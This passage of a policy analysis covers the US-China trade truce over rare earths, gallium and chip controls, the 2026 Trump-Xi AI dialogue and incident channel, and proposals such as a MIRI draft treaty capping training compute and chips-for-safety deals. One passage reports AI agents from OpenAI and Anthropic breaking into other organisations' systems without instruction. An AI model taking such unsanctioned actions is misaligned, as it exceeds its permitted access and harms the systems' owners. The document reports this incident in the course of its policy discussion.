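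China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, initially until 27 November 2026. It kept a separate ban on exporting dual-use goods to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). American arms makers therefore gained less from the truce than carmakers did.

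The BIS regulation *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the affiliates rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless the bureau extended the suspension. China's ban on gallium would likewise have returned if Beijing had done nothing, so either government could end its part of the truce by taking no action.

### Deliveries, delays and the pause in new controls

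The truce had no inspectors and no agreed schedule of mineral deliveries. According to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026), American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. Such complaints are hard to settle because a shipment may be late for different reasons. An official may have held it back for leverage, the ministry may have had too many applications, or the buyer may have refused to say what the magnets were for. By contrast, inspectors in Iran could at least count centrifuges and compare the number with a limit.

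American companies also faced long waits at home. In a March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, Koren and colleagues found that 56% had waited more than 180 days on average for BIS to review a licence, and 54% had lost business because of delays. Slow reviews can let a government restrict a good deal of trade without announcing it.

China also kept using its controls against American allies. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan, where companies process Chinese rare earths for American customers. Public data suggest its rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78% in the first two months. The White House had said China's general licences would benefit American users and their suppliers "around the world". If some of the missing shipments were meant for those suppliers, China was giving the United States less than the White House had announced.

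The United States largely stopped issuing new controls on China. Koren and her colleagues wrote in 2026 that the Busan talks had "effectively" paused every export control action that might affect China. Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington held off on new technology curbs and China kept critical minerals flowing. Neither side's official account of Busan contains this general promise, so neither could easily prove that the other had broken it.

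### The extension to January 2027

On 23 September 2026, as Xi arrived for a state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. Bessent had met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng to see whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He said China was keeping its promise on soybeans but buying less of other American farm products than it had pledged.

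Both governments formalized the extension on 9 November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect that day, and China announced it would keep its October 2025 controls on hold until 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

A week later Washington issued its rule on chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign ministry said this "runs counter to the consensus" between the two sides and promised "necessary measures". China could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the gallium ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The new date falls 17 days after the rest of the truce ends on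 10 January, so China can see what Washington does then before deciding about gallium.

Talks continued in the meantime. The two governments had already agreed to discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and to set up a working group on agriculture, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). A new Board of Trade met for the first time on 13 November, by video. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen six days later. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). By late November they had not announced the bigger deal that Bessent wanted, and the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

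### Substitutes built during the truce

Both governments used the time to become less dependent on each other. The White House fact sheet that announced China's concessions also listed new critical minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand. In July 2025, a few weeks after the London talks, the Pentagon had agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years to protect it if Chinese producers cut their prices.

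China did the same with chip-design software. The American restrictions lasted only about six weeks, but Koren and colleagues report that Beijing moved funding to Chinese makers of the software and felt no less urgency after the restrictions ended. China had promoted home-grown software for years, so the restrictions probably accelerated an existing effort. They still look like a poor trade for Washington, because they gave China another reason to replace products in which American companies led the world, and at most recovered magnet supplies that the United States had been getting before April.

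### Whether trading controls makes them weaker

Koren and colleagues argue that this kind of bartering harms the United States more than it helps. Washington tells its allies that a control is essential to national security and asks them to adopt it too. If it then trades the control for soybeans or magnets, the allies have reason to doubt that claim and may fear being left to enforce a rule Washington has dropped. Foreign customers also learn that American supplies can stop without warning, and they begin to design products that don't need them. Once the government has put its controls into a trade deal, it also finds it harder to issue new ones that it needs for security.

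The United States had used export controls as bargaining chips before, so the claim that it never had is overstated. The Clinton administration held back satellite licences in 2000 and agreed to resume processing them in return for Chinese rules on missile exports. But that deal required China to change the conduct that the sanctions punished, which is easier to defend on security grounds than trading controls for farm purchases.

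Koren and her colleagues want Washington and Beijing to negotiate guardrails for export controls in general. These could set standards for adding items to control lists, blacklisting companies and delisting them, checking who uses the goods, and applying rules to products made abroad. They also want the United States to impose controls with small groups of allies, because changes through the Wassenaar Arrangement take about three years and Russia can block them.

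Such guardrails would be a form of self-limitation, since each government would restrict its own ability to withhold exports from the other. Published rules would be easy to monitor, but licensing delays would not. A larger difficulty is that the two sides disagree about what counts as security. American officials regard advanced AI chips as a military matter, whatever a Chinese buyer says it will use them for. China is unlikely to sign standards that endorse that view, and Washington is unlikely to accept any that rule it out. The two governments might still be able to agree on procedure, such as giving 60 days' notice before a new control takes effect.

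The same events can also be read as evidence that mutual vulnerability already restrains both governments. Each round of escalation in 2025 ended within about three months, once companies on both sides began to suffer. In November 2026 China let the gallium suspension continue even though it considered the new chip rule a breach. A nuclear first strike could destroy the other side's ability to retaliate, but if China cut off magnets, the United States could still withhold software. Neither government therefore gains much by acting first, and each can wait.

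Mutual vulnerability is a fair explanation of how the confrontations ended, but it did not prevent them from starting, and it may be temporary. An American magnet industry would reduce the harm China could do in retaliation, making it safer for Washington to impose new controls. Chinese chip-design software would do the same for Beijing. These substitutes would work rather like the missile defences of the 1960s. The ABM Treaty limited such defences to keep the United States and the Soviet Union exposed to each other's missiles, but the truce does not limit substitutes, and hardly any government would agree to remain dependent on a rival. If one side expects to become independent much sooner, the other has a reason to use its leverage while it still works.

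### China's draft controls on AI, and what the truce limited

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

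China's leverage in 2025 came from materials, so a control on AI itself would give it something new to withhold. The immediate effect on American companies might be small, since they can keep using Chinese models whose weights are already public. The control would matter more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, or if a foreign company wanted to buy a Chinese developer's unpublished methods. Beijing could also offer to suspend the draft control in exchange for looser chip controls, as it suspended the October 2025 rules in exchange for a pause in the affiliates rule. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, and a control can serve that purpose and still be useful in a negotiation.

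The draft did not break the truce's written terms, which suspend particular rules but do not prohibit new ones. Washington relied on the same gap when it issued its chip rule a month later. Even the limit on denial was therefore narrow and lasted only until the next expiry date.

The truce set no limits on chips, data centres or AI models. If anything, it let both countries build them faster. China suspended its October 2025 rules, which would have allowed it to refuse or delay materials for the factories and machines that produce American AI chips. Washington withdrew its restrictions on design software, which had hindered Chinese chip designers. The truce gave companies steadier supplies and reduced the immediate risk of another trade confrontation, but it gave neither government a reason to expect the other to slow its AI development.

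## The 2026 Trump–Xi agreements on AI

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials also described an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. Neither government announced limits on the computing power its developers may use, the models they may train or the systems they may deploy.

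### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only the final decision, so either country can still use AI to interpret radar data or recommend targets, which can shape what a leader believes when deciding. The two leaders set no test for human control and provided for no inspections.

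Both sides gave up little by making the promise. American policy since 2022 had already required a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and few leaders would want to hand such a decision to a machine. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each side had its own reasons for the policy and that the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

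In May 2024, the United States sent technical experts to a meeting on AI in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into political and trade disputes. In July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. About two weeks after the Lima statement, the Biden administration tightened its chip controls again, but neither government withdrew the statement.

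### Beijing, May 2026

AI became more urgent for both governments on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to protect their own systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

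Chinese officials at first suspected American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that they later worried American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed.

The White House's summary of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The AI commitment came from officials speaking afterwards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to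 an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. A dialogue is a weaker commitment than a protocol, and neither official mentioned limits on a government's own AI.

Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in an interview with his colleague Ryan Hass that the two governments adopt non-binding safety guidelines for the most advanced models, so that criminals could not pick whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards (Hass and Chan, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*). He also wanted the governments to share some information about attempted misuse and set up an emergency hotline. By the end of September they had agreed to a version of the hotline.

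### Washington, September 2026

On the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Trump expected no guardrails from the summit. Xi urged both countries at the meeting to keep AI under human control, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship' as Xi ugres US, China to keep AI* (2026).

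The White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the text quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses it for AI in general, so the name does little to define the dialogue's subject.

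The other result was a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments announced it and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In talks before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. But it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

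Washington and Moscow faced the same gap after they set up their hotline in 1963. They partly filled it in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. An AI incident is harder to define. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being told to. If such an agent broke into a Chinese power company and Washington kept quiet, Beijing might take the intrusion for an American government attack. A warning could prevent that mistake, but it would also reveal a weakness in an American model and perhaps in the Chinese company's defences.

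A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The White House soon made clear that it wanted little from the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* quotes him as saying that the United States was "leading now" and that he wanted it to stay in front. According to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), both leaders had rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI development.

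### Shenzhen, November 2026

The official Chinese account of the meeting on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's proposal. The one agreement it reported between the two sides was to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It did not mention the AI dialogue, the incident channel, guardrails or military decisions. It also called the technology artificial intelligence, although the White House had announced in September that both leaders would call it super intelligence.

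The American claims came from interviews. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought at least minimum guardrails would be good, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Trump's tone had changed from two months earlier, when he wanted no guardrails, but his policy is less clear, because on the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders' approaches as contrasting.

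Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, AsiaOne reports. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and he later said no major operation should be launched without a human.

These are three different promises. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the last would allow a general to order an attack and then let AI choose every target. Bessent also did not explain what it means for a human to be "involved". An officer who approved 200 strikes an hour would have 18 seconds for each and could do little more than trust the AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

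Bessent's claim may be true even though Xinhua did not report it. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China had already called for weapons to remain under human control, and Xi's general remark could cover military decisions too. But the two governments have no published joint text to consult if they disagree about what Xi accepted. James Baker had a similar problem in 1991, when he announced a Chinese promise on missile exports in firmer words than the Chinese Foreign Ministry used.

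### What the promises limit

| Promise | Public basis | Kind | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Joint affirmation by Biden and Xi | Limit on conduct | No |
| AI dialogue (May and September 2026) | Officials' remarks in May; White House text in September | Information sharing | Yes, it can see whether meetings take place |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Announcements by both governments | Information sharing | Partly, but it may not learn of unreported incidents |
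| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump's interview | Undefined | No |
| Humans in major military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | Limit on conduct | No |

None of these limits a capability, and even the limits on conduct would be very hard to verify. Satellites could photograph missile silos in 1972, but they cannot show whether a targeting program waits for an officer's approval, and a government could remove that step with a software update. Each side would have to rely on intelligence or let outsiders inspect its command systems, which militaries would be extremely reluctant to show a rival.

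The nearest thing to an American limit on deployment is an executive order that Trump signed in June. It asks developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Compliance is voluntary, and Trump made no commitment to China to keep the order in force.

The military understanding could help crisis stability if each side believed it. A commander who thinks the enemy's machines will fire without orders has reason to automate his own response. Chan warned before the Beijing summit that both militaries might feel pressed to adopt AI quickly, with less human oversight. That pressure would be greatest in a crisis, when an unverified promise would also be least reassuring. The agreements do not improve arms race stability, because both countries can keep building AI as fast as they like.

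### The case for talks without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share what they know about three dangers: cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts could compare how they test models before release, keep them inside safe environments, and make them do what users intend. MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should not try to limit anyone's AI, and neither government would adopt a measure on condition that the other did. They call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

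Their proposal depends on excluding several subjects from the talks. The United States should not offer more powerful chips in return for Chinese limits on open models, or use safety talks to press China to stop publishing its models. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. China should not expect access to the best American models, even for defence. Under the proposal, each delegation would also combine senior officials with technical experts, to avoid repeating the mismatch in Geneva.

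Others want agreements that go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, thinks the two governments could define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the two sides may eventually agree on red lines, but only after rebuilding a minimum of trust.

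The modest version has much to recommend it, because better tests of whether a model will help someone make a pathogen are useful to both countries even if they distrust each other. But officials who explain their tests may also reveal what the tests miss, or how a model could be used to attack them. Coe and Vaynman describe a more severe form of this problem in arms inspections. It will probably keep the most valuable information out of the exchange. The talks might then make accidents and misuse less likely without slowing the competition, which is all that MacCarthy and Schonander ask of them.

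### Chinese views of talks under restrictions

Chinese leaders have not publicly made AI talks conditional on access to chips. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety only three days after Washington issued its rule on chips in foreign data centres. Lee's account of Mythos suggests that one reason is that if American models can find flaws in Chinese networks, China gains from rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis, regardless of chip sales.

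This does not mean that Beijing accepts the restrictions. Chan expected Xi to seek a "floor" under the competition, meaning some assurance that Washington would not keep widening its efforts to hold back Chinese AI, but nothing announced at the three summits provides one. Asia Times (2026) reported before the Washington summit that Chinese state media and commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls further. They also thought that more curbs would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, and that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead. People who believe their position will improve with time have little reason to concede much in return for eased restrictions.

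Scholars have been more hopeful. Ten days after the Beijing summit, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and said the meeting had helped make the two countries' approach to the subject more pragmatic. In autumn, an expert committee linked to China's internet regulator published a report on the safety of advanced AI. MacCarthy (2026) says in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the report used much the same vocabulary and threat assessments as Western work, which should at least make technical talks easier.

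Triolo, writing in the DigiChina forum, suggested that Washington consider letting China use advanced American models to protect its infrastructure. This would ease restrictions on China in a way that directly addresses a shared danger. But a model that finds flaws for a defender to repair can also find them for an attacker, and the American government still restricts Mythos 5 to approved American users.

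### Whether AI limits can be kept apart from chip controls

Since 2024 the two governments have made promises about AI while one of them tightened its restrictions on the other. They did so in Lima shortly before new chip controls, and in Shenzhen just after the rule on foreign data centres. By mid-November Congress was also moving towards tighter controls, with measures in the Senate's annual defence bill to give Congress power over advanced chip exports, make companies track their chips and press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, also thinks they need not prevent cooperation on safety. The Cold War offers a stronger precedent, because the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole category of missiles while Western technology controls were strict.

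The talks may also have survived because they required so little of either government. Each promise committed them either to talking or to something they already said they wanted to do. Neither has offered to give up a model or a data centre it wanted, which would be a harder test.

Export controls may not be the main obstacle to a cap on AI. When Trump rejected working with Xi on governing AI, he said he wanted to preserve the American lead, which he would presumably want with or without chip controls. Chan expected neither side to accept binding limits that might put it at a disadvantage. Lifting the controls would therefore not be enough to produce a cap.

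But a cap on computing power would be hard to negotiate without discussing chips. With American export controls still in place, China might remain below an equal cap for years, so its negotiators would probably ask for the chips to catch up, or for a lower cap. American negotiators would have to decide whether a limit on their own computing power was worth having if it meant China's would grow faster. MacCarthy and Schonander can leave export controls off the agenda because they do not ask either government for a cap.

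## Proposals for AI limits and for trading chips for restraint

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed a joint cap on AI, but researchers have worked out several designs. The designs differ most in what each country would concede.

| Design | The United States would give | China would give | Would it cap AI in both countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps on training | Its freedom to train larger models | The same | Yes |
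| A limit mainly on the leader | A slower programme that China can inspect, and perhaps some benefits | Its threat to use force | No, mainly in the United States |
| Chips in return for safety rules | Access to advanced chips | Regulation of its AI developers, with outside checks | Only if the rules include a cap |
| Technology in return for staying out of the race | Some of its discoveries | Its own attempt to build the most powerful AI | No, the United States would carry on |

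### Equal caps on training

The most detailed plan for equal caps comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group. Two of its leaders argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

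The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP, that a developer uses to produce a model.

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), it bans training.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer must submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, a developer needs no permission.

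Between 50 and 100 existing models were over the upper limit in mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so no government could withdraw those. The draft would let people keep using the existing models but ban further training of any of them beyond 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

The upper limit is low, at about a third of the operations DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. If that trend has held, a training run at the limit in late 2026 would produce a model about as capable as one trained with four times as many operations in mid-2025, which is roughly the number DeepSeek used for R1.

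The draft would also require each country, within 120 days, to move every group of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, into facilities that it had declared to an international technical body. The H100 has about the same processing performance as the H200, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. Countries would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The threshold of 16 fits the draft's limits on training, because 16 H100s running at full rated speed need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A group small enough to escape inspection would therefore be nearly useless for a large run.

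The United States and China would each limit their own AI development in exchange for the other doing the same. Together they would impose export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against countries outside the agreement, then sanctions, and as a last resort they would act to disrupt those countries' projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped and nobody else did, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Critics of New START similarly worried that it limited two countries while leaving a third free to build nuclear weapons.

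Each government would gain considerable power over the other's AI industry, because either could refuse or delay approval for any medium-sized training run, much as both now delay export licences. Inspectors would also see code and data that companies regard as their most valuable secrets. The draft forbids them to take data away, but they would remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, a risk that Coe and Vaynman think has prevented most arms agreements.

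They also accept that neither government is ready to sign, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and share information. There is no clear precedent for great powers giving up a powerful military technology without a ready substitute. When Washington and Moscow limited missile defences in 1972, each could still rely on its offensive missiles.

### A limit mainly on the leader

China might care much more about slowing American AI than about the terms that apply to its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes such a case as one of three possible futures. In it, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and an American company working with the government builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the Americans will use the system to develop superintelligence and threatens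 war if they continue.

To avoid the war, the United States agrees to slow down and let China verify this. China has so few chips that most of the monitoring takes place in the United States. In return for not using force, China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

In the Iran deal, the weaker country accepted limits in exchange for relief from the stronger country's sanctions, but in this scenario the stronger country would accept the limits and might also make concessions. This is closer to Fearon's suggestion that a rising state may benefit from limiting itself.

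The arrangement would work only while China had little computing power. If China acquired millions of advanced chips, the United States would want to inspect China too, or would stop complying. Chips would therefore be a poor thing to offer China. Money or access to older models running on American servers would be safer. The United States could also cut off that access if China broke the deal.

Enforcement would be difficult. The United States would keep its chips and engineers and could speed up again within days. China would respond by threatening war, but such a threat is hard to believe when the violation is small or doubtful. A government that had won concessions by threatening war might also try it again, as the Finns feared Stalin would after he asked for their islands. Scher and Thiergart present the scenario as plausible but do not predict it. In it, a leading country might limit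 itself without asking for an equal limit in return.

### Chips in return for safety rules

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the idea to AI. Members would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could expel a rule-breaking member and cut off its supply of advanced chips.

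*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a narrower version, the Secure Chips Agreement. Exporting countries would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country until an international agency had confirmed that the buyer follows agreed safety standards. The agreement is modeled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which ties nuclear exports to international inspection. A country that failed to meet the standards could start buying once it met them.

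Both plans begin with America's allies. Belfield thinks the agency would probably exclude China because of the general rivalry, American fears of espionage and Chinese anger at the chip controls. O'Keefe leaves Chinese membership open but warns that the scheme would be much weaker if China stayed out and built its own chip industry. Belfield also points out that China had no way to earn access to advanced chips under the 2024 controls but would have one under a Secure Chips Agreement. The H200 licences have since given Chinese companies some access without requiring China to do anything in return.

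If China did join, it would accept safety rules and outside checks, and the United States would sell it chips. As in the missile deal of 2000, the United States would ease restrictions in return for a limit on China's conduct. The trade need not slow AI development in either country, because a developer that passed every safety test could still train a larger model, and would have more chips to do it with.

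A member could also take the chips and leave. O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a country defect and "still walk away with shared assets", such as computing power and model weights. Belfield answers that advanced chips go out of date so quickly that a country must keep buying them to stay competitive. This argument is convincing for a country that wants to remain near the front for a decade, but less so for one that thinks a single large training run would be decisive, since it could use the chips it already had.

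Engineers might be able to make chip sales easier to reverse. Belfield describes a chip that needs a new digital certificate periodically and slows down or stops without one. Another design limits how fast chips can exchange data, so that a buyer can run models on them but cannot link thousands together for training. China would object to hardware that Washington could switch off. In 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20. China might more readily accept a system in which every party must approve a large training run, because Beijing could then veto American runs too.

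### When a leader gains by sharing

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a mathematical model to examine when a leader would share technology with a laggard that agreed not to race. The technology in the model is knowledge, such as designs and ways of operating AI safely.

Two states each start with a stock of knowledge, and the leader has more. In every round, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. A state reaches "transformative AI" after some unknown number of discoveries, and this benefits it and harms the other state in every later round.

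Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the deal ends for good and the race resumes.

In one numerical example, a discovery that both states know is worth 0.45 a round to each, and a discovery that only the leader knows is worth 0.9 to the leader. If the leader shares a discovery, it loses 0.45 in every later round and the laggard gains 0.45. In return, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and it avoids the accidents the laggard would have caused, which would have reduced its payoff by an average of 0.25 a round. The laggard also suffers fewer accidents and saves what it would have spent on research, but it gives up its chance of winning. Winning adds 1 a round to a state's payoff, and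 losing subtracts 4.

| Leader's head start, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses, because it has a good chance of overtaking | Would agree | Race |
| 2 | Agrees | Agrees | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would agree | Refuses, because it expects to win anyway | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it does not always occur. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a deal, and no gap leads to a deal if they are very valuable. Lowering the stakes can also make a deal impossible. If the loser loses 1 per round instead of 4, the leader in the example has less to fear from a race and refuses to share whatever the gap.

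A laggard may also accept the technology and race in secret. It can overtake the leader if its research goes well, and it still receives the leader's older discoveries if not. Stafford and Trager find that racing in secret sometimes benefits the laggard, and a leader will not share the technology if it foresees the secret race. Secret research is less attractive when transformative AI is probably far away, or when accidents are very harmful or likely to expose the cheating. A deal can therefore sometimes survive even if the leader cannot monitor the laggard at all.

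Offering money for restraint often works less well than offering technology. A laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. If the payments are regular, the leader pulls further ahead while it pays, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that expects this may never agree. Under the proposal in *The IAEA Solution*, the leader keeps sharing technology because the laggard stays close enough to start racing again.

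Chips fit this model badly. The leader in the model shares old discoveries one at a time, which keeps the gap constant, whereas chips help the receiver make its own discoveries and may narrow the gap. The model therefore gives more support to sharing older AI models or safety methods. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard's abilities are limited. Helping the laggard catch up could end that caution.

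A larger problem is that the laggard must accept defeat. The deal lasts until the leader reaches transformative AI. After that, neither state has another move in the model, and nothing limits what the winner does. China is very unlikely to sign an agreement that guarantees American victory in return for older technology.

Stafford and Trager treat the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that such bargains can work. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to share civilian nuclear technology partly because several countries were close to building a bomb, and most of the others were far enough behind to value the help more than the chance of a weapon. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them. But some research they cite found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. Many of the countries that gave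 up the bomb had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and China has no comparable protector in AI.

### Whether to ease chip controls before a treaty

Some supporters of chip controls want to keep them until the United States can trade them away in a treaty. They argue that China will accept a cap on AI only if it expects to lose an unlimited race. Selling it chips first would give away what the United States has to offer and make racing more attractive to Beijing. They also say the controls have already damaged relations, so easing them would recover little goodwill.

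Opponents reply that a treaty needs trust as well as pressure, and that trust is much scarcer. They argue that the United States would still have plenty of influence over China without the controls. Each further year of controls gives Beijing more reason to think that Washington wants to hold China back whatever China signs. Lifting a hostile measure can improve relations even if it doesn't fully restore them. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, but by 2000 Congress had voted to give China permanent normal trade terms.

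Supporters of pressure are right that easing controls does not by itself produce restraint. Washington relaxed its rules on the H20 and H200 chips and got no limit on Chinese AI in return. But they also assume that the United States will eventually offer to lift the controls in exchange for a cap, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration publicly said what cap would be enough. Without such an offer, the controls put China at a disadvantage without giving it terms it could accept.

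Stafford and Trager's model gives another reason to doubt that more pressure always helps. A larger lead makes the laggard more interested in a deal and the leader less interested. In their numerical example, the leader refuses a deal once the gap widens from two discoveries to three. In September, Trump said that working with Xi on AI would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead, which fits this pattern. Easing the controls too far could also prevent a deal, by bringing China close enough to prefer its chances in a race.

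How much the United States gives up by easing restrictions first depends on how long the talks last. In the invented example from the start, State B has 20 units of compute. After one year, it would have 40 units if restrictions were eased and 32 if they were not; after four years, it would have 320 rather than 131. A short trial would weaken the US position only slightly, but an open-ended one could change the balance before anyone signed an agreement.

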